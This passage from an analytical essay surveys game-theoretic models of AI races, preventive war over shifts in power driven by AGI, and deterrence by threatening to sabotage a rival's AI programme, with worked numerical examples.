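| **1,000** | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

A more dangerous technology therefore widens the region without making either state wait longer. *V* follows a random path over time, as in models of financial options, but the path does not affect these thresholds because they come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. Tan leaves the question of when it is best to deploy for later work.

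He contrasts this result with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, and no terms cancel. If π is now the chance that the strike disarms the rival, the threshold for striking is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with *D*, as the break-even values in the table do. A Lowy Institute commentary applies the argument to Washington and Beijing, describing both as knowing that the technology is unsafe but being more afraid that the other will get it first.

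The cost of ruin does affect the decision if a state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. In the state's view, deploying first would prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous system, which adds *D* times the difference in safety to the benefit of being first. With *D* at 100, a safety advantage of one percentage point offsets the entire cost *I*, so the state would be willing to deploy an AGI with no economic value. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It could even speed up the race if each side thought it was the safer one.

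### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a private liability, under which a state or firm that wants to deploy would give capital to an independent custodian and forfeit the capital if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the first mover pays this penalty, so the penalty does not cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2*D* raises the threshold for deploying to the planner's level, from 1.25 to 51.25 if *D* is 100.

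Tan accepts that no one could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. He expects liability to work better for severe but survivable disasters, and notes that a smaller penalty would still delay deployment. In his formula, the deployer pays the penalty only if the AI proves unsafe, but in his description it forfeits the capital whatever happens. A guaranteed forfeit of 2(1 − π)*D*, or 40 in this example, would have the same effect as a conditional one of 200. In either case, a state at the new threshold still expects to lose 20 by deploying, and it deploys because it would lose just as much by coming second.

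The second change is to share the prize, using a treaty version of the windfall clause. The second state's share must be at least

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

That share is 40 percent when *D* is 10 and 49 percent when *D* is 100, and approaches one-half as *D* grows. At this share both states break even exactly when the planner would deploy, so neither acts at an expected loss. Unlike liability, prize-sharing removes the fear of coming second, but it requires an almost equal split when the danger is great.

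Tan proposes adding verification. Reliable monitoring could slow the race while both states knew that neither was close to AGI. Once one state was about to deploy, monitoring might instead speed up the race, because a laggard that learned of its rival's plans could rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Why the cost of ruin cancels

Tan distinguishes his game from the RAND game by saying that his race has already begun, so the rival's acceleration is the default, not a choice to be deterred. His main result depends on this, because he calculates the payoff from coming second by assuming that the rival deploys now, with a system exactly as unsafe as one's own. In his model, holding back therefore neither prevents nor delays the disaster.

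Suppose instead that both states can wait, and that waiting together is worth 0. Let *V* be 10 and *D* be 100, which is well inside the suicide region. If both try to deploy, which one goes first is random.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −13 |
| **A deploys** | −13, −20 | −16.5, −16.5 |

This is a coordination game. A state does best to deploy if its rival deploys, as Tan argues, but to wait if its rival waits. It should wait if it thinks there is more than a 21 percent chance that its rival will too. This threshold falls from 54 percent when *D* is 50 to 10 percent when *D* is 200, so a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier after all. In this version, Tan's suicide region is the range of *V* in which mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both equilibria. It widens with *D* because a larger catastrophe keeps mutual waiting an equilibrium at higher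 values of AGI.

The date of the rival's deployment matters too. If the rival would not deploy for a few years, and the chance of safety would rise from 80 to 90 percent in that time, deploying today would add ten percentage points to the risk of ruin. With *D* at 100, *V* would then have to exceed 13.75, rather than 1.25, for being first to be better than being second.

If the United States were certain that China was about to deploy an equally dangerous system, and could do nothing to stop it, the size of the disaster should not change its decision. Tan's algebra is right about that case, but he assumes the certainty. He also points out that the race between the two countries sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about extinction. That fits his model, but it fits equally well with a coordination game in which neither side trusts the other.

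There is a little evidence on how people behave. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also based their choices on what their opponent had just done, which suggests that one side's restraint can influence the other's choices. However, a laboratory game cannot reproduce the stakes or secrecy of a contest between governments.

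### Pausing while safety is still within reach

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see and respond to each other's progress. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that this knowledge can make safe. Above that level, disaster is possible, and its hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) stays the same or rises as capability moves further above the safe level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

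A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both keep pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. These two quantities divide the outcomes according to the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger over a whole race:

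- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3, so the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.4 per unit of initial profit by keeping pace with safety and 0.345 by racing. But a firm slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down against a rival that will race regardless, so it races too.

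When firms are already beyond the safe level, their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. If the gap between the technology and safety research is small, the wait is short and both firms pause. If it is large, pausing would mean giving up a long period of growth while remaining exposed to the danger, so they keep racing. When one firm leads, the other races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it do so.

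In this model, higher hazard, faster safety research and more patience all favour pacing. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm whose progress stays hidden for a time can cheat and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, firms can tolerate a hidden period about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Tan because they assume that the rival may slow down in response to the leader and that the leader's own speed determines the danger. A leader can therefore reduce the risk by slowing down, at least until the other firm catches up. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys regardless and one's own deployment adds nothing to the risk. Which model is closer to reality depends partly on how AGI arrives. If it comes through many visible steps, each side has time to respond to the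 other. If one hidden and irreversible deployment decides the outcome, there may be no time to respond, and Tan's comparison becomes more plausible.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows how much depends on observation and trust. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 per unit of time. With one set of payoffs, firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if being ahead has no effect on market share. If each unit of lead multiplies a firm's share relative to its rival's by 2.7, they can continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster before they stop from 22 to 78 percent.

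Still, firms that observe each other perfectly do stop, because each knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If firms strongly suspect that their rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

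### The number of competitors and the size of the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the way each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

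Dziuda gave the reason in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This is close to Tan's argument, but here the loss appears only when there are enough competitors. A firm that can credibly commit to more safety also causes its rivals to slow down. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer, though only when there are few firms.

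*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. Its model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

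| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two labs race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Four labs race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three labs, speed does not affect the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule for all labs** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

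Research can fall almost to zero under the common rule because available computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. Delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

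A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by about 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. About 0.075 of the racing lab's threshold comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from its neglect of the danger to other labs, and the remaining 0.0025 from ordinary impatience.

Gan also lets one of the three labs adopt the common rule's research share alone. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Unilateral restraint therefore helps, which it could not do in Tan's comparison, but it achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule does.

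Raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk caused by racing to about 54 percent. The labs offset some of the benefit by putting more into capability research. On this basis, Gan argues that the White House accord of September 2026, under which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, will not slow the race, because it places no limit on speed.

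These numbers come from a calibration rather than a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the effect of speed on the prize to produce that result. If racing has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race with any positive effect of speed on the prize, because impatience and shared danger alone would make labs go faster than assumed. The median forecasts in surveys of AI researchers are below that level.

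The claim that the contest for the prize drives the race also depends on whether the contest is removed first. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when labs already count all the danger from their own research closes only 39 percent. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when racing carries a 25 percent risk.

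### What carries over from firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their findings on incentives and information seem easiest to carry over. Governments, like firms, may ignore the harm their haste does to others. They are also more likely to hold back if they can see what the rival is doing, and if they agree before capability has moved far beyond safety. In Gan's model, whether a small slowdown by one lab makes others slow down depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When there are only two labs and neither is ahead, the other always slows down too, which is mildly encouraging for a race between two states.

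The payoffs are harder to apply to governments. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace itself. It might also fear that losing the race would end the country's independence, which is worse than a fall in profits. This fear need not lead to a race. In the same model, with a constant hazard, a higher β lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, because each side then loses more from the other's progress in a race. But racing also remains an equilibrium, so the two governments would still have to trust each other.

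Most of the proposed remedies need an authority that can enforce them. The US government can impose liability, audits or a common speed limit on American labs, and the Chinese government can do the same to Chinese labs, but a speed limit set by one country restrains only its own labs. Gan models agreements between countries separately. Merging labs could reduce competition within a country, but no policy can merge the great powers. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published every capability finding, because none could get ahead. Between states, this would require each to share every discovery with its rival immediately.

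Prize-sharing between states faces the same commitment problem as the windfall pledge between firms, but with more at stake, since Tan's formula can require the winner to give up nearly half the value of AGI. A liability bond would need a custodian that neither great power could overrule. Both remedies might work if the winner's advantage were smaller and it still needed trade or cooperation from the loser, but Tan derives them for a race in which the winner dominates.

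States can also use force, but none of these models includes that option. Suppose that a state in Tan's game, with *V* at 10 and *D* at 100, believes its rival is about to deploy. It expects to lose 13 by deploying first and 20 by deploying second. If an attack were certain to stop the rival and changed nothing else, the state would prefer to attack as long as it expected to lose less than 13 by doing so. With *D* at 200, that threshold would rise to 33. *D* would therefore affect a decision to attack, even though it cancels out of the choice between deploying first and second. These figures do not show that war is likely, because a real attack might fail or bring nuclear retaliation.

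## Bargaining models of war and AI-driven shifts in power

A state that could attack a rival's AI programme could also negotiate over it. War destroys lives and wealth, so both states would be better off if they agreed in advance to roughly the division a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain, and writers on AI and war now use his answers.

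### How a bargain can fail

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. The stronger state expects 0.7 from war and the weaker expects 0.1, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 over war.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information. For example, a state may not know whether the rival it is bargaining with has a secret AI capability. The rival would win a war with probability 0.8 if it has the capability and 0.4 if it doesn't, so it will accept a share of 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves the state 0.3. Offering 0.3 leaves the state 0.7 if the rival lacks the capability, but leads to a war worth 0.1 to the state if the rival has it. The low offer is better on average if the chance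 that the rival has the capability is below two-thirds. If that chance is one-half, a rational state would make the low offer knowing that it carries a 50% chance of war. The rival cannot solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak rival would make the same announcement to get the larger offer.

Commitment problems can also cause war, even when both sides have complete information. Fearon described three forms: an expected shift in power, an advantage to whoever strikes first, and a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces all three to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

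Fearon had also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide. Powell replied that states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war but without the losses of fighting. If they do not, it is because the loser would refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

He had a historical reason for looking for causes of war other than incomplete information. In the standard information models, a satisfied state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede it. But in the 1930s Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims, so its earlier uncertainty had delayed the war.

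### A shift in power over two periods

Now suppose the states divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes and each side's payoff falls by 0.1. One state is declining. It would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

Fighting now gives the declining state 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rising state has no reason to offer more than that. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

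| Declining state's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falls from 0.8 to 0.2** | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | War |
| **Falls from 0.8 to 0.7** | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace is possible |
| **Falls from 0.8 to 0.2** | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace is possible |

Even in the first row, a bargain that gave the declining state 1.6 over the two periods and the rising state 0.4 would be better for both than war, which gives them 1.5 and 0.3. But the declining state would have to collect at least 0.6 of that 1.6 in the second period, when the rising state could get 0.7 by fighting and at most 0.4 by keeping the bargain. Both states know this from the start, so the declining state has no reason to believe that the rising state will keep the bargain.

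The figure of 1.1 assumes that the rising state makes the offer in the second period. If the declining state made it, it could get 0.3 in that period, and waiting would yield up to 1.3, still too little to prevent war. Powell's general condition uses this higher figure. Under that condition, war follows when the increase in what the rising state can secure by force is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here the increase is 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the surplus is 0.2.

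The timing of the shift matters as well as its size. Let the second period be worth *T* times as much as the first, because the new balance of power arrives soon or lasts a long time. If the rising state makes the offers, the declining state fights when

*T* × (fall in its chance of winning) > its chance of losing today.

With *T* = 1 and a 0.2 chance of losing today, any fall of more than 0.2 leads to war. The cost of war does not appear in the formula because it reduces the value of attacking now and what the declining state could demand later by the same amount. This no longer holds once war is so costly that the declining state would gain nothing by fighting in the second period. In the first row of the table, peace becomes possible when the cost reaches 0.6, or 0.2 if the declining state makes the last offer.

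A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than either figure, which is the main reason to doubt that a shift in power alone would start one. This reason holds only while both sides believe the loser could still retaliate. Fearon argues that AI will not change this.

### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next. Colin Krainin argued in 2015 that slow shifts can cause preventive war too, provided they persist.

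Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year forever, and states value each year's prize 1 percent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 100. War destroys a tenth of it. The declining state's chance of winning falls by two percentage points a year for 30 years, from 80 to 20 percent. In any one year, the amount the rising state could secure by force grows by less than 2, well below the 10 that peace saves, so a single year's shift gives the declining state no reason to fight. But after 30 years the rising state could secure 72 by force, which is worth about 53 today. Any peaceful settlement must leave the rising state at least that much, so the declining state can get at most 47 from peace, compared with 72 from fighting now.

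Krainin's result depends on states being patient. If they discounted the future by 20 percent a year, the same shift could pass peacefully. The result also depends on the declining state expecting no recovery, so it does not cover a government that thinks it is falling behind in AI this year but will catch up in five years.

### Who would attack whom

The most direct application to AI is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They work in words and scenarios, not equations, but their variables correspond closely to terms in the example. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, lists them from the version that RAND published:

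- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival, or extortion by it, is inevitable

The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to come fast and the first mover's lead to last. In the formula above, a larger advantage means a larger fall in the declining state's chances, while a faster change and a longer-lasting lead increase *T*. The risk is lower if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

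Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they give no numerical estimate. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second may seem surprising because most discussion of preventive war over AI is about a desperate laggard attacking the leader.

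The two-period example gives one possible reason. If the periods are equally long, an evenly matched state never attacks, however far it expects its chance of winning to fall, because a generous settlement in the first period is worth at least as much to it as a 0.5 chance of winning both periods. A state that already has AGI, and would win today with probability 0.9, attacks to avoid any fall of more than 0.1. The leader has more to gain from fighting now and, if its rival is catching up, it is also the state in decline. But this reassurance about laggards no longer holds when *T* is large. If the second period is worth nine times the first, an evenly matched state will fight to avoid a fall of only 0.06.

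In the example, a war always stops the shift. A real attack on data centres might only delay it, and an attack with an even chance of success is worth correspondingly less. The RAND version, as Clark reports, therefore recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no attacker could stop AGI by destroying a few sites. This should help once the sites exist. While they are under construction, though, a rival may see that its chance to attack is disappearing and feel pressed to use it. (States could also interfere with each other's programmes by means short of war.)

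Researchers disagree widely about the danger of preventive war over AI. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the estimates and Hendrycks at the high end. Since nobody has observed such a war, the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what leaders would believe. Clark warns that people who advise governments may give leaders a reason to attack by convincing them that AI will transform the world.

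### Chips, Taiwan and trade

States also bargain over things that make their owner stronger. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Conceding such a thing improves the other side's position in the next negotiation, so it invites further demands. Advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make most of them, are a modern example.

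Feng (2025) built a formal model of that case in *How does uncertainty over a critical asset...*, an honours thesis at Emory University. The three players represent China, Taiwan and the United States, and the asset is Taiwan's chip industry, whose importance depends on how far AI advances.

When none of the three knows the asset's true prospects, better prospects make a war involving all of them more likely, but only up to a point. If the asset would change the balance of power too much, the rising power consistently avoids any action that risks war, presumably because it expects the United States to fight for something so valuable. As the outlook for AI improves, the risk of war over Taiwan could therefore rise at first and later fall.

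The outcome is worse when only Taiwan knows what the asset is worth. Taiwan then rejects any low offer from China and avoids cooperative signals to the United States, to draw the Americans into the war. Uncertainty that all three share can also help by leading the United States to tell Taiwan privately and truthfully whether it would help, even though it would like to leave more of the fighting to Taiwan. These results concern a stylised crisis, and the thesis does not estimate the probability of a real one.

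The rising state may be able to make war less attractive by keeping the prize small. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) applies this idea to trade. In its model, the rising state can remove or keep its trade barriers, and a war would make them permanent. Suppose, in the two-period example, that barriers reduce the prize to 0.3 and the rising state will remove them in the second period if there is peace. The declining state gets 1.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.38 from fighting now and up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from waiting, so it waits, even though its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

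Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States started a trade war with China in 2018 and not earlier. China had been gaining on the United States for decades, but before it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 there was less trade to fight over. Similarly, a state that invaded Taiwan would gain much less if the invasion wrecked the island's chip factories. That argument is weaker for a state that wants to deny the chips to its rival, because destroying the factories would achieve that.

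Another remedy, which Liu and Wen attribute to a 2022 paper by Krainin and others, is for the rising state to open its capital markets to its rival. A declining state that owned part of the rising state's economy would share in its growth. For AI, this would mean letting Chinese investors own shares in American AI labs, or the reverse. This might work for a moderate shift in power, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could confiscate the shares.

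### Whether a leader can promise restraint

The declining state fears how its rival will use its new strength. If a rival that reached AGI first could guarantee the declining state's independence and a share of the benefits, the declining state would have much less reason to attack. In the appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use signalling games to examine what would make such a promise from the United States credible.

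The leader in these games is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. For example, war might lower each side's payoff by 10, while domination would add 100 to an aggressive leader's payoff and nothing to a restrained leader's.

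The leader could try to signal restraint through an expense that it pays regardless of what it does later. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to avoid a war, but an aggressive leader would spend up to 110 because it would also gain the 100. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader would send, so the rival learns nothing. Spreading the expense over several years doesn't help. A costly signal can work in ordinary crises because a sincere state has more reason to pay for it, but here the aggressive leader has more reason to pay.

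A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 in this example. Both types of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it even though it still cannot tell which type it faces.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer depended on them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word. But the loss might matter little to an economy transformed by AI, or the United States might take the chips back by force.

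Another approach is to make the feared action impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building guarantees into the hardware that runs AI. Some guarantees would prevent AI development from significantly changing the balance of power among major states. Others would let the balance change but stop a state's AI from threatening another state's sovereignty, for instance by undermining its nuclear deterrent. In the bargaining example, the first kind would reduce the shift in power, while the second would limit what the rising state could do with its added power.

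Patell and Guest note that the necessary technology could take several years to develop. A general-purpose AI that refused to design weapons might still contribute to research that made weapons possible. The rival would also have to be sure that there was no second, secret AI system without the guarantees.

These difficulties are greatest when the declining state is certain that the rising state is aggressive and will become dominant. If it is less certain, it needs less reassurance. Suppose that in the two-period example a restrained rising state would leave the declining state with 0.7 in the second period, as if power had not shifted, while an aggressive one would leave it with 0.1. Waiting then yields up to 1.7 if the rising state is restrained and up to 1.1 if it is aggressive, while fighting yields 1.5. The declining state therefore attacks only if it thinks the chance that the rising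 state is aggressive is more than one in three.

For that outcome to occur, a decisive advantage must be possible, the rising state must be on course to get it, and that state must want to use it against its rival. If the declining state gives each condition an independent 60 percent chance, the combined probability is 22 percent and it waits. At 70 percent each, the combined probability is 34 percent and it attacks. A modest change in the declining state's estimate of any one condition could therefore prevent or start a war. Patell and Guest add that the promise may only need to hold until the rival catches up.

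Some signals could backfire. If Congress placed new limits on secret weapons derived from AI, foreign governments might infer that such weapons would soon exist.

### Ambiguity or speed

The dispute between Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the collection edited by RAND and Perry World House, is partly about which of Fearon's two problems matters more.

Kreps focuses on information, because governments that cannot measure each other's AI tend to assume the worst. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks full AGI may be 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long time for miscalculation. For illustration, a 2 percent annual risk of war amounts to about 33 percent over 20 years, but 6 percent over three. She expects AGI itself to help by letting leaders simulate how a rival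 would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He worries that a state could believe its rival was weeks or months from neutralising its nuclear deterrent, and feel compelled to attack before that happened. He calls this preemptive war, although the motive is preventive in the sense used here. The superpowers had years to develop the doctrines, hotlines and military contacts that steadied the Cold War, but a fast AI race might leave no time for anything similar. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people can intervene. This would be a failure of control more than of bargaining, because nobody would have time to make an offer.

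Both arguments fit the theory. Moving faster shortens the ambiguous period, in which states might misjudge each other, but it also makes the shift in power more abrupt. Which effect is larger depends on the annual risk from ambiguity and the size of the shift, and neither author estimates these. Krainin's result weakens the case for moving slowly, because a gradual but lasting shift can also lead to war. If Brundage is right about the dates, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, so accelerating further would gain little.

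Kreps's case also assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar indicators. She accepts that a state such as China might prefer secrecy, and the editors ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely.

Openness keeps a state from offering too little because it underestimates its rival. But Powell's account of the 1930s suggests that openness may also show a government, beyond doubt, that its rival is about to pull far ahead. In the two-period example, the two sides fight even though both know everything. Evidence of a rival's progress is therefore safest when it comes with some way to limit the resulting shift in power or how the rival can use it.

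### When the AI fails, or nobody knows how strong it is

In the models above, AI changes who would win a war, and the AI always does what its owner wants. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". Adding this risk to a model can change the result even when the shift in power is small.

In the second row of the table, the declining state's chance falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, and waiting yields up to 1.6. If the rising state's AI escaped control, the second prize would be wiped out and each state would lose a further 2. The declining state would then prefer war, mainly to prevent such an accident, if it put the chance of escape above about 4 percent. This assumes that war would stop the programme and that the declining state would not build the same system itself.

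The rising state would suffer from the accident too, so it has a reason to agree to slow down. A shift in power creates no common interest of this kind, because one side gains what the other loses. As in the RAND game, the shared interest in avoiding an accident helps only if both governments take the risk seriously. Otherwise the rising state will see a demand to stop as an attempt to hold it back.

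AI might also fall short of its builders' expectations, in which case a state could fight a preventive war over a shift in power that would not have happened.

Both states may also be uncertain how much a new kind of AI would shift power between them. Powell's example assumes that both states know the odds of winning a war today and tomorrow, while models of private information assume that at least one side knows the truth about itself. But even the AI's developers may not know how much it would help in a war, so disclosing what they know would not settle the question.

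Two governments could then honestly reach incompatible estimates of their chances of winning a war. In the one-period dispute over a prize of 1, suppose each side believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning. If war costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.6 from fighting, and no division of the prize can give both that much. With these costs, no bargain is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

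Sharing intelligence would narrow the gap between the two governments' expectations about a war only if they interpreted the evidence the same way. They might do so for missiles, whose performance they can test. But if an AI system has never been used in war, the two sides could look at the same test results and still disagree about who would win.

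## Models of threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

A state that fears a rival's AI programme can, short of war, threaten to sabotage it. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a strategy based on this threat, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect any bid for AI dominance to provoke preventive sabotage by rivals, and they argue that if every government knows this, none will make such a bid.

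A rival could respond in steps, from covert interference with an AI project to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set out these steps in advance, discuss what would trigger them and accept inspections.

The threat works only if the rival can see the project in time and disrupt it, and the developer believes that the rival would act. The response must also stay limited, because few governments would carry out a threat likely to end in nuclear war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a longer checklist drawn from research on deterrence, including the condition that the threatened loss must outweigh what the developer hopes to gain.

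### The developer's choice

Suppose a state gains *G* if it completes its project undisturbed and loses *R* if a rival stops it. Let *k* be the chance that a rival finds and stops the project, and let giving up the project be worth 0. The threat deters the state if

*kR* > (1 − *k*)*G*,

which means that *k* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *R*). With *G* = 10 and *R* = 5, the threshold is two-thirds.

That is a demanding number, because *k* combines three chances: that the rival sees the project in time, that it decides to act, and that the sabotage works. If the three are equal and independent, each has to be above 87 percent. Suppose they start at 95, 95 and 90 percent. The developer can then escape the threat in several ways:

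| Developer's precaution | Effect | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 81% |
| **Hides the project** | Chance of detection falls to 75% | 64% |
| **Hardens the site** | Chance that sabotage works falls to 70% | 63% |
| **Keeps copies at three sites** | Rival must disable all three, with a 90% chance at each | 66% |

Any one of these precautions brings *k* below two-thirds, but they can interfere with each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme security against theft would probably concentrate a project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

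The threshold also depends on the size of the prize, *G*. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an enormous payoff from superintelligence would destabilise deterrence by rewarding aggressive action. In the inequality, raising *G* from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 67 to 95 percent, and if *G* were infinite, only certain failure would deter. A government that took loss of control seriously would value the project less, which would lower the threshold. If it saw a 30 percent chance that the AI would escape and cause a loss of 10, *G* would fall from 10 to 4 and the threshold to 44 percent.

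A state may also lose something by giving up the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged. If giving up means a loss of *C*, then *k* must exceed (*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *R*) for the threat to deter, which is 80 percent when *C* is 2. If *C* equals *R*, as they suggest it roughly does, a state has nothing to lose by going ahead, and no chance of sabotage short of certainty will deter it.

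MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart from a saved version of a model, and even the well-known Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a sabotaged state still expects to win a quarter of the prize later, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If it still expects to win half, the later gain cancels the damage and the threat has no effect. MIRI concludes that a saboteur would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which is more likely to lead to war.

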